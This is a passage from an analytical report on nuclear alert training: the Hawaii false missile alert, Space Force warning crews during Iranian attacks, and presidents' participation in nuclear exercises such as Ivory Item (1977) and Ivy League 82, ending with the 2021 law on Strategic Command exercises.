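| 8:07 | The officer sends a live missile alert to the whole state |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds the alert, the first sign to the room that it has gone out |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency stops further transmission, which does not recall the alert or give an all-clear |
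| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:24 | The governor, who had not known his Twitter password, passes it on |
| 8:30 | The agency calls FEMA about using the alert system for a correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends the correction to phones and broadcasters |

If the officer's statement is true, the officer did almost exactly what the drills had taught. The officer heard the call, chose the alert and sent it within about two minutes, though Pacific Command already knew there was no missile. The procedure did not require anyone to check with a colleague or supervisor first.

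The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley could not rule out that the officer had known it was a drill and picked the wrong menu item, a slip that better software could prevent. Wiley noted in the officer's favour that they had accurately remembered the words "this is not a drill".

The correction took 38 minutes because the agency had repeatedly practised sending alerts but had never considered that it might send a false one, and had no procedure for correcting it. Its managers knew almost immediately that there was no missile, but they had to decide which type of message to use, phone FEMA twice before anyone answered, and write the correction. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay.

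### Reporting real missiles

On the night of 7 January 2020, Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. A crew at Buckley in Colorado detected them by satellite. In the Air Force Times' *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021), the crew said they trained all the time on invented scenarios and recordings of past events. They had also expected this attack since the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani four days earlier, and had arranged the satellites' sensors to watch for it.

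The missiles were in the air for about six minutes. The crew had to identify their type, path and likely targets, and issued the warning in less than half the time the rules allow. As reports piled up, they cut parts of the standard wording and passed on only the most important information. So they could adapt a drilled routine under pressure, at least in a situation they had prepared for. The squadron's commander said it had felt "like any other day", except that they all knew the missiles were heading towards Americans. Another officer remembered being angry.

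The attack killed no one, although 110 people needed treatment for brain injuries. CBS News reported that a Space Force general said Americans would have died if the warning officer had not done her job "better than her training". But troops had several hours' notice, according to Task & Purpose's *US troops in Iraq had several hours of warning*, and commanders had already evacuated part of the force. It is therefore hard to say how many lives the satellite warning itself saved.

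Iran fired more than 150 missiles at Israel in April 2024 and about 200 more that October. Between the two attacks, the Space Force created new training scenarios based on lessons from the first and upgraded its software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’*. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) profiles Olivia Lane, an officer who handled warnings from Qatar in April, became an instructor at Buckley, and led a satellite crew in October. The crew cut processing times by more than 38 per cent.

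This is the closest thing in the public record to a before-and-after test of training for warning crews, and the result is encouraging. The new scenarios probably helped, but nobody can say how much, because the software had also changed, the crews had gained experience in April, and the figure comes from the Space Force's own publicity.

In 2025, Iran fired missiles at the US base at al-Udeid in Qatar. The following month, BBC reporters watched a drill at Buckley in which someone shouted "Launch Iran" and the room answered "Copy launch Iran" (*'Sparring in space'*). Thorndike's theory of identical elements predicts that skills will transfer well from drills that so closely resemble the attacks crews expect. Task & Purpose's *Iran war demonstrates a ‘combat credible’ Space Force, top guardian says* describes crews tracking Iranian missiles again in the war of 2026. One warning squadron banned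 its members from drinking alcohol as the war began, according to Stassis (2026), *Space Force squadron barred from alcohol amid US-Israeli strikes on Iran*.

### Why an attack on the homeland would be different

Crews at Buckley now have much more experience of real launches than most of their Cold War predecessors could have had of real attacks. A Space Force general said in 2025 that the missile warning unit had tracked thousands of launches and tens of thousands of other heat sources in two years (Buckley Space Force Base, 2025). Crews get quick feedback because they can compare their predictions with where each missile lands. This practice should make them faster and better at recognising what they see.

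The crew's experience with the 2020 launch from Iran is weak preparation for deciding whether a nuclear attack is real. They knew who was likely to attack and roughly when, so the launch confirmed what they expected. A warning of a surprise attack on the United States would contradict almost everything a crew expected that night.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. If a crew wrongly warns a base in Iraq, people run to a bunker and lose some sleep. A missed attack could kill them, so it makes sense to report quickly and correct the details later. One of the officers on duty in 2020 said the crew tries to be accurate but getting the message out fast matters most. In a nuclear alert, a hasty report of high confidence could help persuade a president to launch missiles that no one can recall. Because the same units provide both kinds of warning, the habit of reporting quickly, which saves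 lives when a base is attacked, could be dangerous in a nuclear alert.

The crews in Colorado were not under attack either. They feared for colleagues thousands of miles away, but in a nuclear attack they would have to think about their own families and perhaps their own deaths.

A nuclear alert might also begin during a conventional war that had already damaged the warning system. The head of US Space Command said that Iranian attacks hit key radars in 2026 (Novelly (2026), *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve,’*). In 1979 and 1980, crews caught the errors largely because working sensors showed no missiles, but crews can't use the lack of detections from a destroyed radar to judge whether missiles are coming.

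### Why these cases can't give a success rate

Crews' success in the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 is too little evidence to show that they can be relied on to catch false alarms. Suppose that each conference was an equally hard test. If crews had only a 47 per cent chance of passing each one, they would still pass all four about 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Four successes therefore can't rule out even a failure rate of about one in two. The thousands of routine conferences add little evidence, because most were easy.

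The list of cases is also incomplete. The public did not know about a third false alert in the spring of 1980, on 28 May, until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. Blair reported that warning failures continued after 1980. Since every known warning of a nuclear attack was false, the cases can't show how often crews would dismiss a real one.

The circumstances may have been lucky too. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that officials would have been jumpier if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, since only about a week separated the test errors of March 1980 from the real Soviet launches. In 1979, Brown drew the more comforting lesson that human judgement could override the computers. Both can be right, since people did catch the errors, but they had working sensors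 and there was no war going on.

### How real should an exercise feel?

People who know they are in an exercise don't feel the fear of a real alert. One of the officers at Buckley in 2020 suggested that knowing "this is not a drill" made a difference. But the more an exercise resembles an attack, the more likely someone is to act as if it were real. Although accidental, the alarms in Colorado in 1979 and Hawaii in 2018 were probably among the most realistic exercises ever held. The Soviet Union apparently also had an accident with a training tape in the 1970s.

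In Colorado, simulated data reached people who were not taking part in an exercise. In Hawaii, one of the people taking part in an exercise apparently didn't know it was one. Running exercises on separate computers would prevent the first kind of accident. It would not stop someone from believing a drill was real, but it could stop that person's actions from having any effect outside the room.

Before November 1979, NORAD asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds. It later got a $16 million test centre away from its headquarters, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. The table shows the main safeguards that followed the false alarms.

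| Weakness | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| NORAD tested software on the live warning system | A separate test centre |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending to other command posts | A display of outgoing messages, and an alarm if one reports an attack |
| Messages for checking the lines looked like attack warnings | A different format with no missile numbers |
| SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft at any sign of attack | Under most conditions, the duty officer first compares NORAD's data with the sensors' |
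| One officer in Hawaii could send an alert alone | Two officers must approve every alert and test |
| Hawaii's day supervisor misunderstood the plan for the drill | Supervisors get advance notice of every drill |
| Hawaii had no correction ready | A prepared message for correcting a false alert |

Hawaii also asked its software supplier to make the test and live systems look more different. Both had used the same screen, login and question, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" Wiley found that other alert software used colours, watermarks or numbering to mark a test. Later in 2018, the FCC began to require broadcasters and others who send emergency alerts to report a false alert within 24 hours of learning of it, according to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*.

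Hawaii suspended its missile drills while it investigated. That was understandable, but an agency that stops practising will eventually get worse at sending real alerts. Wiley criticised the unusual number of no-notice drills and noted that other agencies normally schedule theirs. Trainers can announce a drill without revealing what will happen in it. This keeps the surprise that helped Landman's pilots, and the crew won't mistake the drill for a real emergency.

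A drill that crews know is a drill would be less frightening than one they believed was real. But the experiments on stress training got their results with people who knew they were in a study. No one has shown that deceiving crews about whether an attack is real would add anything, and the Hawaii alert showed the harm it can do. Trainers have good reason to tell crews when an exercise is a drill and to add pressure in other ways.

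The label on an exercise also needs to stay visible. In Hawaii the label was a few spoken words at the start and end of a recording, and one person in three apparently missed them. At NORAD on 6 March 1980 it was a set of lights, and nobody was misled even after test data went out as real. Reliable labels would also help in a real alert, because if every exercise has its lights on, a crew that sees missiles on the screen and no lights can at least rule out a scheduled drill and use its three minutes to check the sensors.

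## What did Carter and Reagan do in the exercises of 1977 and 1982?

Warning crews have had false alarms to learn from, but presidents have had only exercises. The public record describes just two of these in any detail. Jimmy Carter took part in Ivory Item in 1977, and Ronald Reagan visited Ivy League 82 in 1982. Much of the file on each exercise is still secret, and after Carter's exercise the Pentagon ordered participants to destroy any recordings.

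### A handbook that no president had tried

Carter thought a president had a duty to learn the emergency procedures for a nuclear attack. In a memo for the National Security Council's *NSC Annual Report* (1977), his staff called those procedures "neglected rusty and out of date". A drill in March 1977 to evacuate the White House had gone badly. By July, after months of repairs to the system, staff could run the drill in 19 minutes.

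A 1974 directive called for frequent contact between military planners and the president so that the war plans would match what he wanted, but apparently none took place under Nixon or Ford. A general on the Joint Staff told Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, that Nixon had avoided the subject and that Ford was "hardly enthusiastic".

The planners had therefore been guessing when they wrote the decision handbook, the booklet in the football that sets out the attack options. Carter's staff wrote, probably with some exaggeration, that they had worked for years "without a single clue from a President". Burr (2025) describes how Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what he would have to say to order an immediate strike. They gave him a copy of the first handbook in 1963. But no president is known to have tried using the handbook in a drill until 1977.

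### Five months of trials

General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, set up Ivory Item on 5 May 1977. His order, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise IVORY ITEM* (1977), describes a no-notice exercise to test the missile attack conference. The president, the defense secretary or the chairman could start an exercise. The command centre would alert the participants over ordinary phones, call the roll, and reconvene them on secure lines. A duty officer at the Pentagon would then talk them through the handbook.

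Harold Brown, the defense secretary, started the first trial on 12 May. An aide to General Brown then proposed adding a simulated attack by more than 250 missiles, some heading for the Washington area. After a second trial ran into problems on 1 June, the Joint Staff recommended that senior participants get briefings on the warning systems and the handbook. It was confident that the duty officers could lead the call, but less sure that they could answer questions a president might well ask about the consequences of each option, such as how many people it would kill.

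Some of the trials failed for much simpler reasons. On 28 September, Harold Brown could not get his commanders onto a secure call. Odom (1977), in *The IVORY ITEM That Never Was*, reported that one admiral was in New Delhi without a secure phone and that several commanders could not reach theirs in time. Odom thought they could have used open lines in a real attack. Odom (1977), in *Ivory Item*, reported that the exercise two days later went very well, except that Brzezinski missed it because the duty officer forgot to connect the White House switchboard.

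The trials were useful because they exposed these faults before the president joined. But the staff had been practising for nearly five months, so Carter's first call was probably smoother than a real one would have been.

### Carter on the line

On 6 October 1977, Carter took part in a simulated missile attack conference, the first known to involve a president. The others on the call included Vice President Walter Mondale, Harold Brown, Brzezinski and the Joint Chiefs.

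The scenario was an attack by Soviet land-based missiles. Charles Duncan, the deputy defense secretary, told Carter a week later that the planners had chosen it to "give time for dialogue". He warned that in a real crisis there might be 17 minutes for land-based missiles and little more than five for submarine-launched ones. The summaries of the papers describe these figures as warning times in one place and times for decisions in another. If they are times for decisions, that would help explain why 17 minutes is so much shorter than the 25 minutes' warning in Reagan's 1982 briefing.

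David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, described the call to the National Security Archive (2024). He remembered "a cacophony of voices" from more than 20 people on the line, most of whom Carter had never met. Carter asked how he could take advice from people when he didn't know who they were. Aaron was recalling this after 46 years, so the number may be wrong, but Odom's rough notes from the time record Carter's remark that everybody's executive assistant was on the line.

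Briefing papers written for the exercises list three possible responses to a surprise attack. Two were versions of the same "major attack option", which probably involved hundreds of warheads and possibly well over a thousand. The smaller version spared the Soviet government so there would be someone left to negotiate with. The third response is still secret.

No released document records what Carter decided. The National Security Archive thinks he probably ordered retaliation, but it cannot confirm that or determine whether he would have launched before the Soviet missiles landed. A former Pentagon official told the writer Daniel Ford that in exercises Carter would announce that he had made a decision but tell nobody what it was, except perhaps Harold Brown, because he didn't want the whole system to anticipate him. If he did the same on 6 October, most people on the call never learned his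 choice.

General Brown then ordered the commanders to destroy any tapes or transcripts and to tell everyone who had access to the discussion that the president's comments were highly sensitive. Carter's published diary for the day does not mention the exercise.

### What changed after October

In response to Carter's complaint about the crowd, Brzezinski asked Harold Brown to exclude unnecessary people from the next call. General Brown told commanders to answer the phone themselves, without extensions, speakers or recorders, but he let the head of Strategic Air Command keep one speaker on the balcony of his command centre (Brown, in *Exercise IVORY ITEM*).

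General Hill, who commanded the air defences, wanted a speaker too, because his staff could help him advise the president. The Joint Chiefs turned him down at first and were still discussing it in August 1978. His request was reasonable, because in a real alert those staff would be interpreting the sensor data. Leaving them off the call made it easier for the president to follow but less realistic.

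Carter also found the handbook too complicated and wanted a "more succinct checklist". Within weeks the Pentagon was working on a simpler presentation of the three responses and a revised procedure that related decision time to the forces launched. Carter and his senior advisers met on 17 November to discuss the handbook and on 28 November to go through the procedures step by step. In his diary he called it "unbelievable" that no president had done this before, and noted that the detailed drill had taken eleven months to schedule.

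On 28 November Carter also asked about reports of fighting in places such as Europe or the Pacific. General Brown then told the commanders that the missile attack conference would change to include such reports. This was probably the most valuable change for judging whether an attack is real, because a warning is more believable if a war has already begun. Almost anyone would have found a crowded call annoying, but the planners needed the president himself to tell them he wanted this information.

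The exercise changed the war plan itself much less than Carter's staff suggested. They wrote that it had triggered the first revisions based on a president's guidance, but later in the same memo they admitted that he had not yet directed any specific changes to the options. The National Security Archive found no sign that he questioned the targets or the level of damage the planners expected. The documented changes were to who spoke, what they reported and how the options were presented on the page.

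In December, Harold Brown sent Carter a Department of Defense memo, *IVORY ITEM and Surprise Attack Response Procedures*, in which he defended the short list of options. He explained that the list was short because a massive surprise attack would leave little time or information, and that a crisis that built up slowly would allow many more options. He suggested that future discussions might focus more on that kind of crisis. He also welcomed Carter's request to watch an exercise from the Pentagon command centre.

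Carter visited the centre on 28 January 1978, although it is unclear whether he saw an exercise there. Odom (1978) noted in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit* that the president seemed unaware of some of the warning satellites' weaknesses. Carter's questions about them led the Joint Staff to write two new scenarios, one in which Soviet saboteurs cut the satellites' ground links in Colorado and one in which submarine-launched missiles did. General Rogers told the group that a nuclear war a few years earlier would have gone "rather poorly" and that Ivory Item had improved matters remarkably. He was praising the military's own programme, but the failed calls of September suggest he was right about the earlier problems.

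Carter may have taken part in more of these exercises. Robert Rosenberg, who had worked on the National Security Council staff, remembered a series of them, including one that "ground to a halt" after the officers playing the Soviet side destroyed US command centres. No released document confirms that Carter took part in any exercise after October, but this is weak evidence that he didn't, because there were orders to keep his part secret.

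### Reagan's briefings

Reagan had several short briefings before a long one. Just before his inauguration in January 1981, General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, discussed US nuclear forces with him, and a military aide described the White House emergency plans. When a gunman shot Reagan that March, the car that rushed him to hospital left the aide with the nuclear football behind at the hotel, and the card with his codes later turned up in a shoe, according to Burr. Reagan's recovery may have delayed further briefings.

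On November 15, 1981, Reagan flew on the airborne command post and heard a general describe the military command system. The next day an aide explained the football in more detail. On the 17th Jones took him through a simulated missile attack conference at the Pentagon. This is the closest Reagan is known to have come to Carter's exercise, but the National Security Archive calls it a run-through, and nothing released so far shows whether he had to choose a response.

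Reagan's aides still thought he knew too little. Thomas Reed, a national security aide and former Air Force secretary, wrote on 4 February 1982 that Reagan had not yet been briefed on the US war plan, the Soviet plan the Pentagon assumed, or the plans for evacuating him. Reed (1982), in *President's Participation in March 1-5 Exercises*, called these briefings "absolutely essential" for the country's safety and Reagan's own. He reported a proposal to brief Reagan for an hour on each of two days, but said the briefings could be condensed to one hour if necessary.

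Reagan's official diary lists a "special briefing" in the White House Situation Room on 26 February. Censors have removed the subject, but it was very likely the war plan. The prepared outline included a warning that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans if there was no civil defence. It then covered the main kinds of Soviet target, the size of the available attacks and the time Reagan would have.

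The outline was misleading about sparing cities as well as about launch under attack. In principle, Reagan could exempt some targets from a strike, including cities. But according to Frank Miller, a former Defense Department official, the planners had defined "city" so oddly that an attack sparing the cities would still have obliterated them. Reagan could not have discovered this by listening, and an exercise might not have revealed it either, because a simulated order doesn't show where the real warheads would land. Someone would have had to check whether the target list actually spared the cities.

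Reed remembered another briefing the next day on how Reagan would receive information and send orders, although the official diary does not record it. He thought Reagan absorbed it all well and was trying to grasp the "incredible consequences" of a nuclear exchange. Reed had arranged the briefings, so he had some incentive to think they had gone well.

### Ivy League 82

Ivy League 82 was a command post exercise, in which headquarters staff practice making decisions and sending messages without moving forces. It ran from 1 to 5 March 1982 alongside Nine Lives, which tested ways to disperse and support the president's possible successors, and REX 82 Alpha, which tested whether the civil government could keep working. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise IVY LEAGUE 82* (1981) lists 17 broad objectives, including assessing an attack and communicating despite enemy jamming and false messages.

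In August 1981 the planners expected the president to participate, at least in the part about keeping the government running (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Exercise IVY LEAGUE*, 1981). By January they were asking for less, and Richard Stilwell, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that Reagan's participation was "not essential", though it would add realism and educate him (Department of Defense, *Exercise IVY LEAGUE*, 1982). Carlucci (1982), the deputy defense secretary, invited Reagan to watch the decision to use the war plan, from 6:45 to 7:15 p.m. on 4 March. He also asked Reagan to support the use of surrogates, people who stand in for leaders.

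The White House had already planned a visit on 1 March and a phone call on 5 March instead. There is no sign that Reagan watched the decision on 4 March.

William Rogers, Nixon's former secretary of state, played the president, and Richard Helms, a former head of the CIA, played the vice president. In a letter attached to North (1982), *Presidential Letter to William P Rogers on Exercise Participation*, Reagan told Rogers that the role needed someone trusted and knowledgeable who was "not directly associated" with the administration. Reagan did not say why, but perhaps he wanted someone whose decisions nobody would treat as a clue to what he himself would do.

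Senior officials also had a chance to discuss the issues beforehand. Jones (1981), in *Exercise IVY LEAGUE 82*, invited the defense secretary to Petite League, a three-hour seminar on nuclear decisions in a growing crisis and a general war. It took place on Saturday 27 February.

On the first day of the exercise, Reagan visited the Situation Room and sat with Rogers. Reed recalled that Reagan saw a preview of the Soviet attack in which much of the United States turned into "a sea of red". On the last day, Reagan phoned the players from his ranch. He told them he prayed that the country would never have to use the procedures, but that it was better off for having tested them.

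#### The scenario in the press and in the documents

Three weeks later John Fialka described the exercise in the Wall Street Journal, relying on unnamed "high government officials". The detailed scenario is still classified, but planning papers released since then outline it. The table compares Fialka's account with those papers.

| Part of the scenario | Declassified planning papers | Fialka's report |
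|---|---|---|
| Background | A worldwide crisis, 34 days of mobilisation, and war under way in Europe and at sea | Attacks on US forces in South Korea, Southwest Asia and Europe; Soviet use of chemical weapons |
| First nuclear weapons | Limited nuclear attacks, without details | A Soviet weapon hits a US ship in the Atlantic; the president answers the chemical attacks with tactical nuclear weapons |
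| Attack on North America | A nuclear strike, size not given | 5,000 megatons on the fourth day, including a strike on Washington that kills the president |
| US retaliation | Simulated use of options from the war plan | Helms, as vice president, gives the order from the airborne command post |
| Communications | Satellite failures, jamming and false messages | The hotline to Moscow fails |

The two accounts agree quite well. Carlucci's invitation also puts the decision to use the war plan on 4 March, the fourth day. But the planning papers show only what the organisers intended, so the evidence that the fictional president died and that Helms gave the order comes from the press report. A separate account says the players applauded when Helms gave the order, but it has no source and deserves little weight.

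If Fialka was right, the surrogate president used nuclear weapons early in the war but died before the decision on massive retaliation. That would have been good practice for the succession, but not even the president's stand-in would have practised the decision a short alert would force on a president.

The pace was also very different from that of Carter's exercise. The organisers planned to run the scenario in real time. The surrogate president's timetable for 4 March included meetings with ambassadors, lunch and some personal time, then a National Security Council meeting at 6 p.m. This pace suits a war that escalates over days, which Chambers and colleagues think a president is more likely to face than a sudden attack. But the timetable also gives the player a fair idea of when the big decision will come.

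### Too many messages and too little advice

In *DDI Participation in NINE LIVES IV and IVY LEAGUE 82 Exercises* (Gates, 1982), Robert Gates, then head of analysis at the CIA, passed on several critiques from colleagues who had taken part. John McMahon, the agency's executive director, made the sharpest comments on Ivy League. He found the scenario for the Petite League seminar "disturbingly" authentic, but thought the intelligence in the main exercise served the president badly.

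Early in the exercise, the reports to the president stated facts without assessing what they meant. As the war went on, nobody filtered what reached him, and he was "inundated" with reports that did not deserve his attention. The lines to the military commanders also filled up, and less urgent messages never arrived. McMahon reported that 9 per cent of the classified information went over open phone lines, even though the organisers had warned players in writing that they would listen in.

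McMahon had a stake in the remedy, since he wanted the CIA to join the next exercise from the start. But overload was also a problem in Nine Lives. A CIA officer who supported one of the possible successors wrote that his team became "cable junkies", who responded to each message and stopped trying to anticipate events. Three people were not enough to process the traffic. Some of the overload was artificial, because organisers had asked beforehand for enough messages to keep people busy. Still, the team's focus on the latest message fits research showing that stress narrows attention.

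The same officer called Nine Lives a mixture of "realistic and implausible play". About 30 people were supposed to run a world war and a country of 250 million. Shortly after a huge exchange of missiles, with both sides' bombers only three hours from their targets, the people in the command post were mainly discussing how to reassemble Congress.

He had joined with four working days' notice and no formal preparation. His team was supporting Richard Schweiker, the secretary of health and human services, who struggled to understand the briefing on the war plan. Schweiker had served on the armed services committees of both the House and the Senate, which made him better prepared than most possible successors. His difficulty suggests that the briefing probably required too much prior knowledge. Carter had made a similar complaint about the handbook more than four years earlier, but the problem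 had not been fixed throughout the system.

### Being told, watching, standing in and deciding

Carter and Reagan prepared for a nuclear decision in different ways. The table lists separately what the president could learn from each kind of preparation and what everyone else could learn about him.

| Form of preparation | Example | What the president could learn | What staff could learn about the president |
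|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Reagan, 26 February 1982 | The options and the time available, as the briefers described them | What he asked about |
| Observing | Reagan, 1 March 1982 | How an attack might look from the Situation Room | That he supported the exercise |
| Using a surrogate | Rogers, 1–5 March 1982 | Very little, unless someone reported back | Nothing |
| Deciding in person | Carter, 6 October 1977 | How the call sounds, and what he could not follow | How he wanted to receive advice and options |

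A surrogate is more useful than the table suggests. Any president would struggle with unfiltered reports and overloaded phone lines, so the organisers could learn about those problems from Rogers as well as from Reagan. Rogers could also spend days on the exercise, whereas Reagan gave it part of an afternoon and a phone call. But Rogers could not tell the planners whether Reagan would prefer a checklist to a thick handbook, or want to hear about fighting in Europe. And Rogers was the one who gained the experience, though he would have had no part in a real decision.

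Observing seems to have taught the least. Reagan did not have to interrupt anyone, ask how certain a report was or choose between two bad options, so he could not find out which of these he would do badly. His interest helped the exercise, though. The CIA officer in Nine Lives took the president's closing phone call as proof that the programme had support at the top.

Deciding in person gave better results in 1977, but Carter's exercise was not a severe test. The planners chose a scenario that left time to talk, and the staff were well rehearsed. It isn't known whether Carter used the code card or knew the call was coming. A single call of this kind also falls far short of stress exposure training, and there is no sign that anyone taught either president about stress or how to cope with it.

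Neither exercise seems to have given a president, or his surrogate, any feedback on his decisions. The Joint Chiefs described Ivy League as a "no fault exercise", in which critics would examine the plans and procedures but not second-guess the players' basic decisions. Distinguished volunteers would probably not have agreed to take part otherwise. In Ivory Item, Carter apparently kept his decisions to himself, so almost nobody could have discussed them with him.

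Carter had a good reason for secrecy. If planners had known that he usually retaliated early, they might have prepared that order in advance and framed their advice around it, making it harder for him to wait. But his own staff wrote that they could not know what the president wanted if he never dealt with these situations. Carter seems to have found a sensible compromise by telling the planners what he needed in order to decide, but not what he would decide. A private talk with Harold Brown after each exercise could have addressed the remaining problem, because Brown could have checked whether the option Carter chose would have had the effect he expected.

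## Why do leaders so rarely take part, and should the law require it?

Very little is public about what presidents after Reagan have practised. There seems to be no public record of any of them choosing a response to a nuclear attack in an exercise. Some may have done so in secret, since the Pentagon also tried hard to hide Carter's part in Ivory Item.

### One president or two?

Sharon Weiner, who studies nuclear policy at American University, made the best-known claim about presidents' participation. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Nuclear Deterrence Policy and Strategy* (2021), she said that, according to her research, only one president had ever joined these drills when asked, and the others had sent a delegate. She didn't name the president, but Pincus identified him as Carter in *Can Congress Require the President to be More Involved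 in Nuclear Drills?*

Angus King, the senator who chaired the hearing, called this "shocking". King, who would have no say in a launch, had taken part in an exercise four or five years earlier and found it "stunning", so he had apparently had more practice than most presidents.

Whether Weiner was right depends on what counts as taking part. If a run-through counts, at least two presidents have taken part, because General Jones took Reagan through a simulated missile attack conference in November 1981. If taking part means choosing a response, there is no evidence that Reagan did, and no released document records what Carter chose. Her remark about delegates fits 1982 well, when William Rogers played the president. But her count is an expert's summary of a very incomplete record. She gave the senators no list of invitations and refusals, and her written evidence, *Statement of Sharon K. Weiner*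 (Weiner, 2021), did not discuss drills.

Other senior officials have practised a little more. The writer James Mann reported in 2004 that Dick Cheney, then a congressman, and Donald Rumsfeld, then running a drug company, joined secret exercises in the 1980s on keeping the government going after a nuclear attack. Both therefore had some practice when Cheney later became vice president and Rumsfeld defense secretary. The journalist Fred Kaplan described a game that Barack Obama's senior advisers played without him late in his presidency, in which Russia used a nuclear weapon during a war in the Baltics.

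In February 2020, Mark Esper, Donald Trump's defense secretary, played himself in an exercise at Strategic Command's headquarters. In the scenario, Russia fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at a site on NATO territory during a war in Europe. Pentagon officials told reporters that the exercise included a limited nuclear response. Esper practised advising a president, which is a large part of a defense secretary's job in such a crisis, but Trump got no practice from it.

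### Why it is easy to stay away

Some presidents seem to have disliked the subject, as Nixon reportedly did. But planners also have an incentive to use a surrogate, who turns up on time and stays for five days, as Ivy League showed. The president saves an evening, and nobody notices his lack of practice unless there is a real alert.

Strategic Command's main annual exercise, Global Thunder, can also run without the president. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that bomber crews in one earlier round responded to an attack "under simulated Presidential direction". Cecil Haney, who then led Strategic Command, said the scenarios would drive the thinking needed "to provide the president options" (quoted in Nystrom, *Team Offutt Provides Information Warfare Edge to Global Thunder 17*). His staff therefore practised preparing options but couldn't find out whether the president would understand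 them.

### What the House wanted and what Congress passed

Soon after the hearing, members of both armed services committees tried to change this through the defence act for fiscal year 2022. The House text would have required the president to take part in a large nuclear command exercise during the first year of each term. Defense Daily reported that the text allowed case-by-case waivers for wars and other crises. According to Pincus, the Senate committee asked only that senior civilian and military officials be involved.

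The law that passed in December 2021 was much closer to the Senate's version. It is section 499b of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Participation in United States Strategic Command strategic deterrence exercises*, and covers the annual exercises of fiscal years 2022 to 2032.

| Person | What the law asks |
|---|---|
| President | No duty to take part; staff must offer a briefing at least once every four years |
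| National security adviser | Encouraged to take part in even-numbered years |
| Deputy national security adviser | Encouraged to take part in odd-numbered years |
| Under secretary of defense for policy | Must take part |
| Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Must take part |
| Leaders of a regional command | At least two of four named officers must take part if the scenario concerns their region |
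| Vice president, defense secretary and chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Not on the list of participants |

The last row oddly omits the defense secretary and the chairman, two of the people a president would most want on the call. The officials who must attend can do so "in whole or in part", so an hour would probably be enough. If the House text had used the same phrase for the president, Reagan's visit and phone call in 1982 might have met the requirement.

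The briefing requirement is also weaker than it looks. The briefing covers that year's exercise and its main findings, so a president would hear how other people performed. If one president is briefed just before leaving office, the next could serve almost a full term before another briefing is due. The House wanted the president to practise in the first year, when a new president needs it most.

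Congress does not seem to have changed the law since. The official text certified in August 2025 lists no amendments, and PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §499b*, an unofficial copy based on a later release of the code, has the same opening words.

### Has anyone complied?

Congress may know whether the president has been briefed, because the law requires a report on each exercise. Within 30 days, the head of Strategic Command must report who the main participants were, what went wrong in senior leaders' decision-making, and whether the president received a briefing. The defense secretary must send Congress an unedited copy within 60 days of the exercise. On a plain reading of the law, the first presidential briefing was due by about the end of 2025, but there seems to be no public confirmation that either Joe Biden or Trump received one.

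The law does not name an exercise. Global Thunder is the obvious candidate, although The Aviationist's *STRATCOM Kicks Off Global Thunder 26 Nuclear Command & Control Exercise* (2025) mentions that it has a sister exercise. *Global Strike Airmen strengthen strategic readiness during Global Thunder 26* (Tate, 2025) reports that Global Thunder 26 ran from 21 to 26 October 2025. At one base in North Dakota, it involved two bomb wings and a missile wing.

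Global Thunder 27 began on 22 October 2026. Strategic Command did not disclose how long it would last, which aircraft would fly or where (Hessoun, 2026, *Exercice nucléaire aux États-Unis*), so it is unlikely to announce whether the national security adviser took part. It is also unclear whether the law encouraged the adviser or the deputy to take part. The exercise began in an even-numbered calendar year, which points to the adviser, but in fiscal year 2027, which would point to the deputy.

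### Should presidents have to practise?

Weiner drew on her virtual reality study of a nuclear crisis to describe to the senators what an untrained president would face. One person keeps pointing out that the silo missiles could be gone in 15 minutes, while another wants the president to leave the White House. The intelligence is uncertain, and the president may never have been through anything like it. Ivory Item gives a more direct reason for practice. Carter learned from a single call that he could not tell who was advising him, and the staff fixed the problem.

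Taking part has been voluntary for decades, and leaders have practiced very little. A president who volunteers for a nuclear drill might also look eager for war to an opponent at home or a government abroad. If the law required every president to do one in the first year, nobody could read much into it.

The best argument against requiring presidents to take part is that their choices in an exercise would be valuable secrets. An adversary who learned that a president usually waited, or usually struck back early, could plan around it. This worry is realistic, because within a few years of the Obama game Kaplan could report in his book which advisers had argued for or against a nuclear response. The Pentagon itself publicised Esper's exercise within a day.

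Supporters of compulsory practice can reply that the exercise could stop before the choice, when the president says, "I have what I need to decide." Planners could have made most of the documented improvements after Ivory Item without knowing Carter's answer. However, the president would never practise the hardest step, at least in front of staff. A private session with one trusted adviser could cover some of it.

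Lack of time is a weaker objection, because a full day of practice would take up less than 0.1 per cent of a four-year term. The main difficulty is setting a date and keeping to it. Carter's detailed drill took eleven months to schedule. A legal deadline could help leaders do both.

But one exercise per term is probably too little to keep a president's skills fresh, since the extra retention from overlearning disappears within weeks. The staff would retain what they learned about the president for longer, because they could write it into the briefing and the checklist. So the House proposal would probably have done more to adapt the system to the president than to train the president for an alert.

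A single exercise could also mislead a leader. Weiner's written statement cites research showing that people in a crisis tend to assume it is "just like" something they recently experienced, and to think they have more control than they do. She was arguing that leaders can't be relied on to decide rationally, but the research also suggests a danger of poor training. A president whose only exercise simulated a massive Russian attack might mistake a false alarm for a real attack.

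The remedy is to vary the scenarios and include some in which the reported attack turns out to be a false alarm. Landman's results with pilots suggest that varied practice works better than rehearsing a known problem, but it takes more than one session and so more of a president's time. Presidents who never practise can be overconfident too, because they have had no chance to discover what they would do badly.

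#### Can Congress make a president attend?

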